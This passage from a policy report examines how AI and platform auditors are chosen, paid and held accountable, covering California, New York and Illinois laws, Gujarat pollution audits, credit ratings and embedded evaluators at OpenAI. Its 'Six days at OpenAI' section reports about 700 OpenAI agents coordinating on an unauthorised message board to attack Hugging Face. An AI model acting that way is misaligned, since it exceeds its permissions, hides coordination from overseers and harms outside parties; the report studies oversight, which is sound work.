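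An audit could still have consequences, because a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the AI Act's maximum fine is at least 3% of turnover. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because they are liable only for what they have written down.

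### California: rules for auditors

California has twice considered mandatory audits of frontier AI developers without adopting them. The governor vetoed the first bill in 2024. An earlier version of the second, SB 53, would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal among several changes made to address opposition. SB 53 became law in 2025 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

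On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate the auditors instead. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls one of them, SB 813, a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments. That description is fair, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any company to undergo an audit.

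Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their expertise and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing designated organisations, for example over conflicts of interest, poor documentation or cybersecurity lapses. Designated organisations will report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but they do not have to publish their audit results.

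The designated organisations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. They may not depend on these companies operationally or for their management. The EU's Code also rules out financial dependence, while California says more explicitly that an ordinary fee is acceptable.

Earlier drafts went further in two respects, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows:

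- **Legal protection.** If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.
- **Public standards.** A state commission would have developed standards for assessing AI systems. The agency now has to consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an auditor.

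The loss of legal protection gives companies one less reason to volunteer for audits, but it also prevents a developer from choosing the most lenient certifier and using its certificate in court. Without public standards, auditors and their clients set more of the audit criteria themselves, as they do under the DSA.

The second law creates a public register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test that only measures what a model can do would probably not qualify.

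Registered auditors may not audit their own earlier work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They may not assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would have banned auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, which would help anyone later investigating a poor audit.

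AB 1405 requires auditors to list in their reports anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence. This would make missing conclusions like those in the DSA audits easy to spot. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

The law gives licensed accounting firms special treatment by counting them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants, would also investigate complaints about them. This avoids duplicate rules, but accountants' professional standards were not designed for testing AI models, and the same kind of firm performed most of the platform audits.

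For other auditors, registration is weaker than a licence because AB 1405 does not provide for an entrance examination or routine inspections. The agency publishes information about auditors' qualifications and methods, and it can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. California will therefore have a way to exclude bad auditors, which the EU lacks for DSA audits.

### New York State: the audit duty that disappeared

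As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors to verify their compliance, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 replaced its text. The New York State Senate's version of the amendment has sections on transparency, reporting and violations, but none on audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires independent audits of developers' compliance programmes.

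The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its heavier duties apply above a $500 million revenue threshold, the same as in Illinois and California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

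New York's RAISE Act still requires a large developer that releases a model to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The developer can lawfully report that none were involved. It chooses any evaluators and can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information from the published report.

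A later bill published by the New York State Senate would restore the audit. It would make large developers hire a "third party verifier" every year to assess whether they follow their own frameworks. Like the Illinois law, it would let the developer choose the verifier and would use the developer's framework as the main standard.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

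The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Nobody can use it to legally force a company to appoint an auditor, open its records, publish the findings or fix what the auditor criticises. A company that breaks a public promise to the president may still face political consequences. Meta signed the accord, although it refused to sign the EU's Code.

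The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules only if the federal text *requires* audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

### New York City: three years of audits with a formula

New York City's Local Law 144, adopted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers only hiring and promotion in the city. Employers and employment agencies must not use certain automated tools for these decisions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer or the tool's vendor can choose the auditor, but the auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses such a tool.

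The city's rules prescribe the main calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

Two competent auditors with the same data should therefore get nearly the same ratio, which nobody could expect from two auditors of systemic risk. But the ratio does not cover age or disability, or show whether the tool chooses good candidates. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it may face claims under other laws against discrimination.

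Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the published audits. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit that they could find.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer that lets a recruiter make the final choice can argue that its tool does neither. Outsiders can't easily check this, so the researchers could not tell whether an employer's silence was lawful, which explains the paper's title.

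In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, which suggests that some employers did break the rules. The city's consumer protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Braidwood (2026), in *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026*, wrote that the city was rebuilding its enforcement in response. Braidwood's company sells AI compliance services, so he has an interest in stricter enforcement.

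Local Law 144 set clear criteria for its one metric, but it let each employer decide for itself whether the law applied. The DSA largely avoids this problem by having the Commission designate platforms by name. Illinois relies on developers to come forward, but its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less room for argument than Local Law 144's phrase "substantially assist". From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. With only a handful of famous companies to check, a missing name would be much easier to notice than a missing audit among thousands of employers.

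### Precision and choice

The table shows how precisely each arrangement defines the audit criteria and how freely the company can choose its auditor.

| | Precision of the criteria | Freedom to choose the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | Mixed: precise on deadlines and published figures, vague on systemic risk | High, within limits on related services and length of service |
| Illinois | Mixed: precise on what to publish, vague on how safe a model must be | High, if the auditor is competent and has no financial interest in the developer |
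| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Low: detailed rules for auditors, few for what they should find acceptable | High; from 2029 companies must choose a registered auditor for covered audits |
| New York State, RAISE Act | No audit criteria | Complete, including the freedom to have no auditor |
| White House accord | No binding criteria | No binding limits |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | High for the calculation, low for which tools it covers | High, if the auditor is independent of the tool and the employer |

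The laws vary a lot in how precise their criteria are, but hardly at all in who chooses the auditor. Illinois, New York City and the DSA leave that choice to the companies, and California only narrows the list of candidates. Comparing these laws can therefore show the effect of more precise criteria, but not the effect of having someone else appoint the auditor.

A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would also let developers choose their own auditors. Under the "Great American AI Act", as DLA Piper (2026) describes it, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to hire one of them for an audit. Licensing would give the government more control over who may audit than California's register does. Virginia has only ordered its officials to study whether a similar system would work.

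## Does it matter that the audited firm pays the auditor?

The DSA and nearly all the American audit laws let the audited company choose, hire and pay its auditor. Evidence on other arrangements therefore comes from other fields, mainly pollution control, bond ratings and company accounts. It suggests that the power to choose and dismiss the auditor matters more than whose money pays the fee.

### When a lenient report pays

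Suppose an auditor discovers a serious failure and can either report it or play it down. If the auditor cares only about money, the lenient report pays when:

*p* × *F* > *q* × *L*

- *F* is the future income the auditor expects from the client.
- *p* is the probability that a strict report will cost the auditor that income.
- *L* is the auditor's loss if someone exposes a false report, including fines, damages and lost reputation.
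- *q* is the probability of that loss.

Suppose an auditor expects €5 million in future fees and has a 50% chance of losing them if it writes a strict report. A false report carries a 2% chance of a €20 million penalty. On average, the strict report costs the auditor €2.5 million and the false one €0.4 million, so the auditor is better off financially writing the false report. The penalty would have to be more than six times as likely, or as large, to change that.

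If a third party assigns the auditor, the company can't dismiss it, so *p* falls. The *p* assumed in the table is 5% rather than zero, because the auditor may still hope for other work from the company. Back-checks of the auditor's work raise *q*. If they cover 20% of audits and expose half of the false reports among them, as assumed in the table, they add about ten percentage points to *q*.

| | Expected loss from a strict report | Expected loss from a false report | Which report pays |
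|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses, no back-checks | 50% × €5m = €2.5m | 2% × €20m = €0.4m | Lenient |
| Company chooses, with back-checks | 50% × €5m = €2.5m | 12% × €20m = €2.4m | Lenient, narrowly |
| Third party assigns, no back-checks | 5% × €5m = €0.25m | 2% × €20m = €0.4m | Strict, narrowly |
| Third party assigns, with back-checks | 5% × €5m = €0.25m | 12% × €20m = €2.4m | Strict |

Assigning auditors without back-checks also does little to stop them from skipping tests. An auditor that skips €0.5 million worth of tests saves more than the expected penalty of €0.4 million. With back-checks, the expected penalty exceeds the saving.

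The inequality leaves out professional pride and treats leniency as a deliberate choice. Brundage and colleagues point out that bias in favour of a client can also be unconscious. Penalties do little against a bias the auditor is unaware of, but assignment at least gives the auditor less reason to please the client.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. As safeguards, an auditor could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000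 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.
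4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and the researchers back-checked a sample of them near the end. For fine dust, the plants' auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors alone cannot explain the result.

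Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the project, puts the drop at 28%. Part of the difference comes from a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

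The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator mostly reserved closures and power cuts for extreme violations, so a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Honest audits of platforms or AI developers would probably also change little if regulators did not act on them.

The experiment cannot show what central payment would achieve by itself, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also expect the parts to depend on each other. Even if a central fund pays, a plant that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, and auditors who earn more can keep the extra money without doing better audits if nobody checks their work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus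 began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing.

According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and back-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random across the state and that plants pay a fixed fee. The plants therefore still pay for the audit, but they can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the price.

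A pollution reading is unusually easy to check, because a second team can sample the same chimney and compare results. Nobody could check a platform's judgement about risks to elections that way.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

The history of American credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until it made the same switch in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings until S&P switched. S&P's ratings then rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared.

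S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that S&P was trying to please paying clients. A general change in the bond market is a less plausible explanation, because it should have affected Moody's ratings too.

But the switch to issuer payment may have made ratings better informed as well as more generous. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a later study of that switch, found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. It argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to more private information.

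An AI developer might likewise be more open with an evaluator it has hired. But this is a weaker reason to let audited firms pay if the law already requires them to give access, as the DSA does. The bond studies also cannot fully separate the effect of paying the agency from the effect of choosing it, since an issuer that pays for a rating has more bargaining power over the agency.

### Rotation and appointment by the regulator

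Under mandatory rotation, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, but only for a limited time. In the inequality, *F* shrinks as the limit approaches, because the auditor will soon lose the client whatever it reports. EU law requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change the firm that audits their accounts after ten years, according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company invites new bids, or to 24 if several firms audit it jointly.

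The evidence on rotation is mixed. Between 2006 and 2012, Italy required companies to change their audit firm after nine years and the partner in charge of the audit after six. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) found that common signs of earnings manipulation fell by 26% to 36% when a new partner took over, and that changing the firm brought no additional improvement. But partners may have been more careful because they knew another firm would eventually see their work, in which case partner rotation would achieve less without firm rotation.

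A new audit firm seems to look at different things than the previous one. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied companies in 29 European countries and found that new firms considerably changed the main issues highlighted in audit reports, while new partners changed them little. This doesn't prove that the new firms did better work. Experience with a client also has value. EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* summarises a 2026 study by Mnif and Bouassida in which longer relationships between auditor and client were associated with better audits.

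The DSA's ten-year limit on keeping the same auditor is therefore a weak safeguard, particularly in the early years, since an auditor in its third year could keep the client for seven more. The company also chooses the next auditor, as X did when it replaced a critical auditor with a milder one.

South Korea goes further. Under rules in effect since 2019, the companies covered choose their own auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that this system is associated with better financial reporting. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) examined regulator appointments at companies suspected of managing their earnings and also concluded that such appointments may improve audits. These studies are the most direct evidence on taking the choice of auditor away from the company, but neither was a controlled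 experiment.

Korean companies complain about the cost. Their average audit fee rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. The first figure predates the system by two years, and both cover all listed companies, so regulator appointments may not explain the whole increase. Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies... 55% Decrease in Re-designation Requests* reports that companies with newly appointed auditors saw little improvement in quality, while investment banks, pension funds and rating agencies viewed the system favourably. Companies have a reason to dislike a stricter auditor, but higher fees may also reflect weaker competition.

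### Other ways to appoint and pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to AI companies paying their own auditors, including funding from insurers, regulators, industry levies and large business customers. They do not yet recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
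| Levy with assignment | The regulator | Regulated companies jointly |
| "Skilled person" report | The regulator, or the company with its approval | The company under review |
| Payment by insurers | The insurer | The company, through its premiums |
| Public funding | A public body | Taxpayers |
| Joint audit | Usually the company | The company, twice for some of the work |

The option closest to the Gujarat experiment is a levy with assignment, in which companies pay into a fund and the regulator assigns auditors at a fixed fee. Setting the fee too low leads to superficial work, and setting it too high wastes money. The regulator could also favour auditors whose findings suit it. Random selection from a list of qualified firms reduces that risk but can pair a company with an auditor poorly suited to it.

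In Britain, a company must pay for a "skilled person" report on itself, but the regulator controls the process. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets financial regulators require a report on a bank or other firm from an outside expert. Section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023 gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, a similar power over online services when it wants to examine a possible breach or the risk of one. Ofcom can appoint the expert itself or require the company to appoint one that Ofcom has nominated or approved. Ofcom also decides what the report must cover, and the company must cooperate.

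This works well when the regulator has a specific suspicion, such as that a platform's age checks fail on its phone app. It is less suited to routine supervision, because the regulator has to know what to ask, and the company may face a large bill for a question it did not choose. The expert may also want to work for the company later.

Regulators may end up appointing the same firms that companies would have hired. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditors' standard methods and long chains of subcontractors could weaken more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. Neither a levy nor a skilled person report prevents this.

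Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider them natural buyers of audits. But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If a policy pays at most €500 million, a €50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a €500 million one. Damage to elections or free expression may never lead to a claim. Insurers also have no reason to pay for audits of AI risks they exclude from their policies, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks.

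A publicly funded auditor doesn't depend on fees from the firms it audits. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. The main objections are that taxpayers pay to check profitable companies, and that a government can cut the budget or change the priorities.

In a joint audit, two firms share the work and both sign the report, so a company seeking a lenient audit needs two lenient firms. If each firm overlooked a given problem 30% of the time and their errors were independent, both would overlook it only 9% of the time. In practice, they may make the same errors if they rely on each other's work or on the same information from the company. Both also have a reason to please the company if it hires them. A regulator could reduce this problem at moderate cost by appointing one of the two.

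### Paying for platform audits

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms to pay for their own audits, so paying auditors from a central fund would require changing the law. The EU already has a way to collect the money. Under Article 43, the Commission charges designated platforms an annual fee for its supervision, up to 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income. A company with a profit of €10 billion pays at most €5 million, and a company that makes a loss pays nothing. An audit levy calculated the same way would make profitable companies pay for audits of their loss-making competitors, so it would need a different basis, such as the expected work on each audit.

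A simpler reform would let each platform keep paying for its own audit but have the Commission assign the auditor for several years at a published rate. There might be too few suitable firms, since a few large accounting firms carry out most of the audits. These firms also sell tax advice, consulting and financial audits to many of the same companies, and Article 37's limits on related services still allow much of this business.

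Other business with the audited firm can easily undo the effect of assignment. In the earlier example, assignment without back-checks worked only because the auditor had a 5% chance of losing €5 million. If a strict report carries a 10% chance of losing that much in consulting work, the expected loss is €0.5 million, and the auditor again gains by being lenient. The Commission would therefore need broader limits on other services, back-checks, or both.

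The Commission could begin back-checks before any change to Article 37, because it can already demand data from platforms and appoint outside experts to help monitor them. Back-checks would work best for precise duties, such as publishing accurate figures. But the DSA sets no fine for careless auditors, so the main penalty would be damage to their reputation.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. Many platform auditors have withheld conclusions, and a bonus for each conclusion might encourage them to reach conclusions without enough evidence. A regulator could instead pay for specified tests, whatever their results.

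### Paying for evaluations of frontier models

Auditors can depend much more on a single client in AI, because there are so few frontier developers. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year, so if all paid the same, losing one would cost it about 7% of its income. An evaluator with four AI clients that paid equally would lose 25% if one left.

AI developers can also compensate evaluators with early access to models or free computing credits to run them. An evaluator that accepts no fee can still depend on these benefits. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid critical findings because they need the developer's cooperation to test its future models.

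Suppose an evaluator expects to receive €1 million in fees from a developer, plus access and credits worth €4 million. If a central fund pays the fees but the developer still controls access and credits, a 50% chance of losing them after a critical report is an expected loss of €2 million. That exceeds the earlier €0.4 million expected penalty for a false report, so the evaluator is still better off financially being lenient. Central payment therefore needs to come with a legal right of access, on terms that the developer cannot make worse after a critical report.

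Banning developers from giving evaluators free credits could do more harm than good, because thorough tests need a lot of computing power. Developers could instead give the credits to a common fund, which would allocate them to evaluators under fixed rules. Until such a fund exists, evaluators could at least publish the value of the credits and other support they receive.

The levy could be small. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum cost of a moderate-assurance audit at $1 million. At that price, ten audits a year would cost $10 million, or $12 million with 20% added for back-checks. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $10 million from a single developer with revenue of $20 billion. But with so few contributors, the fund could lose much of its income if one company left the market, and the companies could jointly lobby for a lower rate. A reserve large enough to pay for several years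 of audits would make the fund more stable.

Fully random assignment would not work well, because a team that specialises in cyberattacks may know little about virology. The regulator could randomly choose a team from those qualified for each risk and keep it in place for two or three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a complex client. Evaluators would lose some independence as they got closer to the developer's staff, but the developer could not end the assignment early or decide who came next.

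If legislators can change only one part of the arrangement, it is better to change who controls appointment and access than who pays the fee. A developer that must pay a fixed sum to an evaluator it cannot dismiss has less influence over the result than one that pays nothing but decides who may test its models.

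## Who could credibly audit a frontier developer?

Taking the choice of auditor away from a developer only helps if somebody competent can take the job. A credible auditor would have to pass five tests:

1. Independence: the developer cannot reward it for a kind report or punish it for a harsh one.
2. Technical skill: it can draw out a model's real abilities and can also examine a company's records and controls.
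3. Secure access: it sees the evidence it needs, including unreleased models, and can keep that evidence from thieves and competitors.
4. Capacity: it has enough qualified people to examine every leading developer regularly.
5. Accountability: somebody outside can discover careless or dishonest work and punish it.

These tests conflict in practice. Some people with the right skills used to work at AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that these people may own shares in their former employer that they cannot sell for some time. A rule against hiring them would make auditors more independent, but also less skilled and fewer in number.

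### Five kinds of candidate

The ratings below are judgements about each group in late 2026, and individual organisations may do better or worse.

| | Independence | Technical skill | Secure access | Capacity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Weak to fair | Strong on records, weak on models | Strong | Strong | Fair |
| Product-testing bodies | Fair | Strong on fixed standards, weak on models | Fair | Fair | Fair |
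| Universities and civil society groups | Strong | Mixed | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Specialist evaluators | Fair | Strong on models, weaker on company controls | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| Consortia | Depends on who appoints them | Strong | Fair | Fair | Weak, unless one member answers for the whole |

Accounting firms have many staff and long experience handling confidential records. Public bodies already inspect their audits of company accounts, though not their work on AI. The firms could easily check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised before a release. In the platform audits, however, they rarely questioned a company's definitions or experimented with its algorithms, and an auditor of frontier models would have to do both constantly. A large firm can buy the missing skills. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting group Accenture, as its first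 embedded evaluator, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. But a large consulting group may also want to sell the developer other services.

Koivula and Tlaie prefer the model of the TÜV, Germany's product-testing bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Its successors now certify cars and medical devices. A body with thousands of customers can survive losing one, which is an advantage over a small AI evaluator. But a boiler inspector knows how much pressure a boiler must withstand, and nobody has a comparable figure for an AI model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.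 Product testers could begin with more settled subjects, such as a developer's information security.

University and civil society groups often have no contract with the developer and little reason to please it, but without a contract they see little that the public cannot. In Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), the researcher and auditor Deb Raji lists the obstacles that AI auditors face, including a lack of protection against retaliation. A company could, for instance, close the account of a researcher who embarrassed it. These groups are better suited to checking auditors' published results by repeating tests on the released model.

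Specialist evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce know the most about testing frontier models, but they are mostly small nonprofits, and there are not enough of them. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study one group of questions, or two person-years of work. The same study at ten developers would take 20 person-years, and four studies at each would take 80. That is a year's work for most of the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-resourced public teams.

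Their independence is also disputed. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Transluce's head of governance, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it:

- Its check on employment misses recent jobs at the developer, past consulting work and pending job offers.
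- It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer, but does not expressly forbid control by one.
- Donors who fund an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back.

Stricter rules on disclosure and waiting periods could fairly easily close the first three gaps. The last is harder to close because evaluators cannot write a standard that obliges a developer to give them access again.

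A consortium could combine the strengths of several groups. An accounting firm might check the release records while METR tests for loss of control and a biology laboratory tests for weapons risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia or subcontracting where no single organisation has all the expertise. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain from a bigger market for audits, but the argument is sound. The main danger is that the members miss a check because each assumes another has done it. The accountants and the technical team might, for example, each rely on the other to check which version of a model went on sale. One member should therefore sign the overall conclusion and answer for everyone's work. With such a leader, a consortium comes closest to passing all five tests.

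### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows how much skilled outsiders can learn when the developer sets the terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the platform in July 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

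METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At one minute per item, one person would need about 146 eight-hour days to read everything, and three people would need about 49 days each. The researchers therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

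Mother Jones concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, but the researchers disclosed the limits themselves, and they could reconstruct how the agents had cooperated only because they had access to internal records. An outside group without that access would have had little beyond OpenAI's own account and what Hugging Face could see. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI granted the access voluntarily. It could have declined to invite the team back after the first two days, and no law would have required it to explain why.

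Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face inquiry, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

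### The AI Office's scores for evaluators

Under the Code of Practice, the provider decides whether an evaluator is qualified and independent. The AI Office wants to make that decision less subjective by scoring evaluators. It presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on 21 October, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It had selected 20 organisations for their experience with evaluations or their writing on AI governance, and experts from 19 took part.

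The proposal sets criteria for evaluators' qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant dangerous field, such as cybersecurity, and have the skills to assess systemic risks in it. They should also be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Workshop participants were broadly positive but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and commented in particular on the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office responded during the workshop and in its report, and says its views may change as the field develops.

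A score is more useful than a pass or fail because it can show that an evaluator is excellent on cyberattacks and mediocre on biology. But averaging scores can hide a lack of independence. If the AI Office rated skill and independence from 0 to 10 and averaged the two, an evaluator with 9 for skill and 3 for independence would get a 6, the same as one with 6 for both. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent great skill from making up for dependence on the provider.

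An evaluator's independence also differs from one job to the next. An evaluator that gets most of its income from Anthropic may be independent of Google. The AI Office could assess an evaluator's skill once for each field, but it would need to check independence for every job.

The workshop's participants had an interest in the result too. Organisations that evaluate models for a living know best which criteria are realistic, but they also have a reason to prefer criteria they already meet and newcomers do not. With so few evaluators available, a system that kept newcomers out would be harmful.

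The scores would concern evaluators whom providers hire. In its call for participants, the European Commission's AI Office excluded the requirements for its own scientific panel and for the experts it can appoint under Article 92. A good score would therefore not automatically qualify an organisation to test a model for the regulator, and it would not give the organisation any right of access.

### From a promise to four pilots

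Embedded evaluation gives outsiders employee-like access for weeks or months and is meant to let them see what ordinary testers cannot. An embedded evaluator could compare successive versions of a model during training, read internal test records, or ask an engineer why the company dropped a particular test.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

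Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. It says evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. The companies have a legitimate worry that an evaluator who knows one developer's training methods could take them to a rival, but evaluators may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is.

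On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from their announcements, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and long quotations in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
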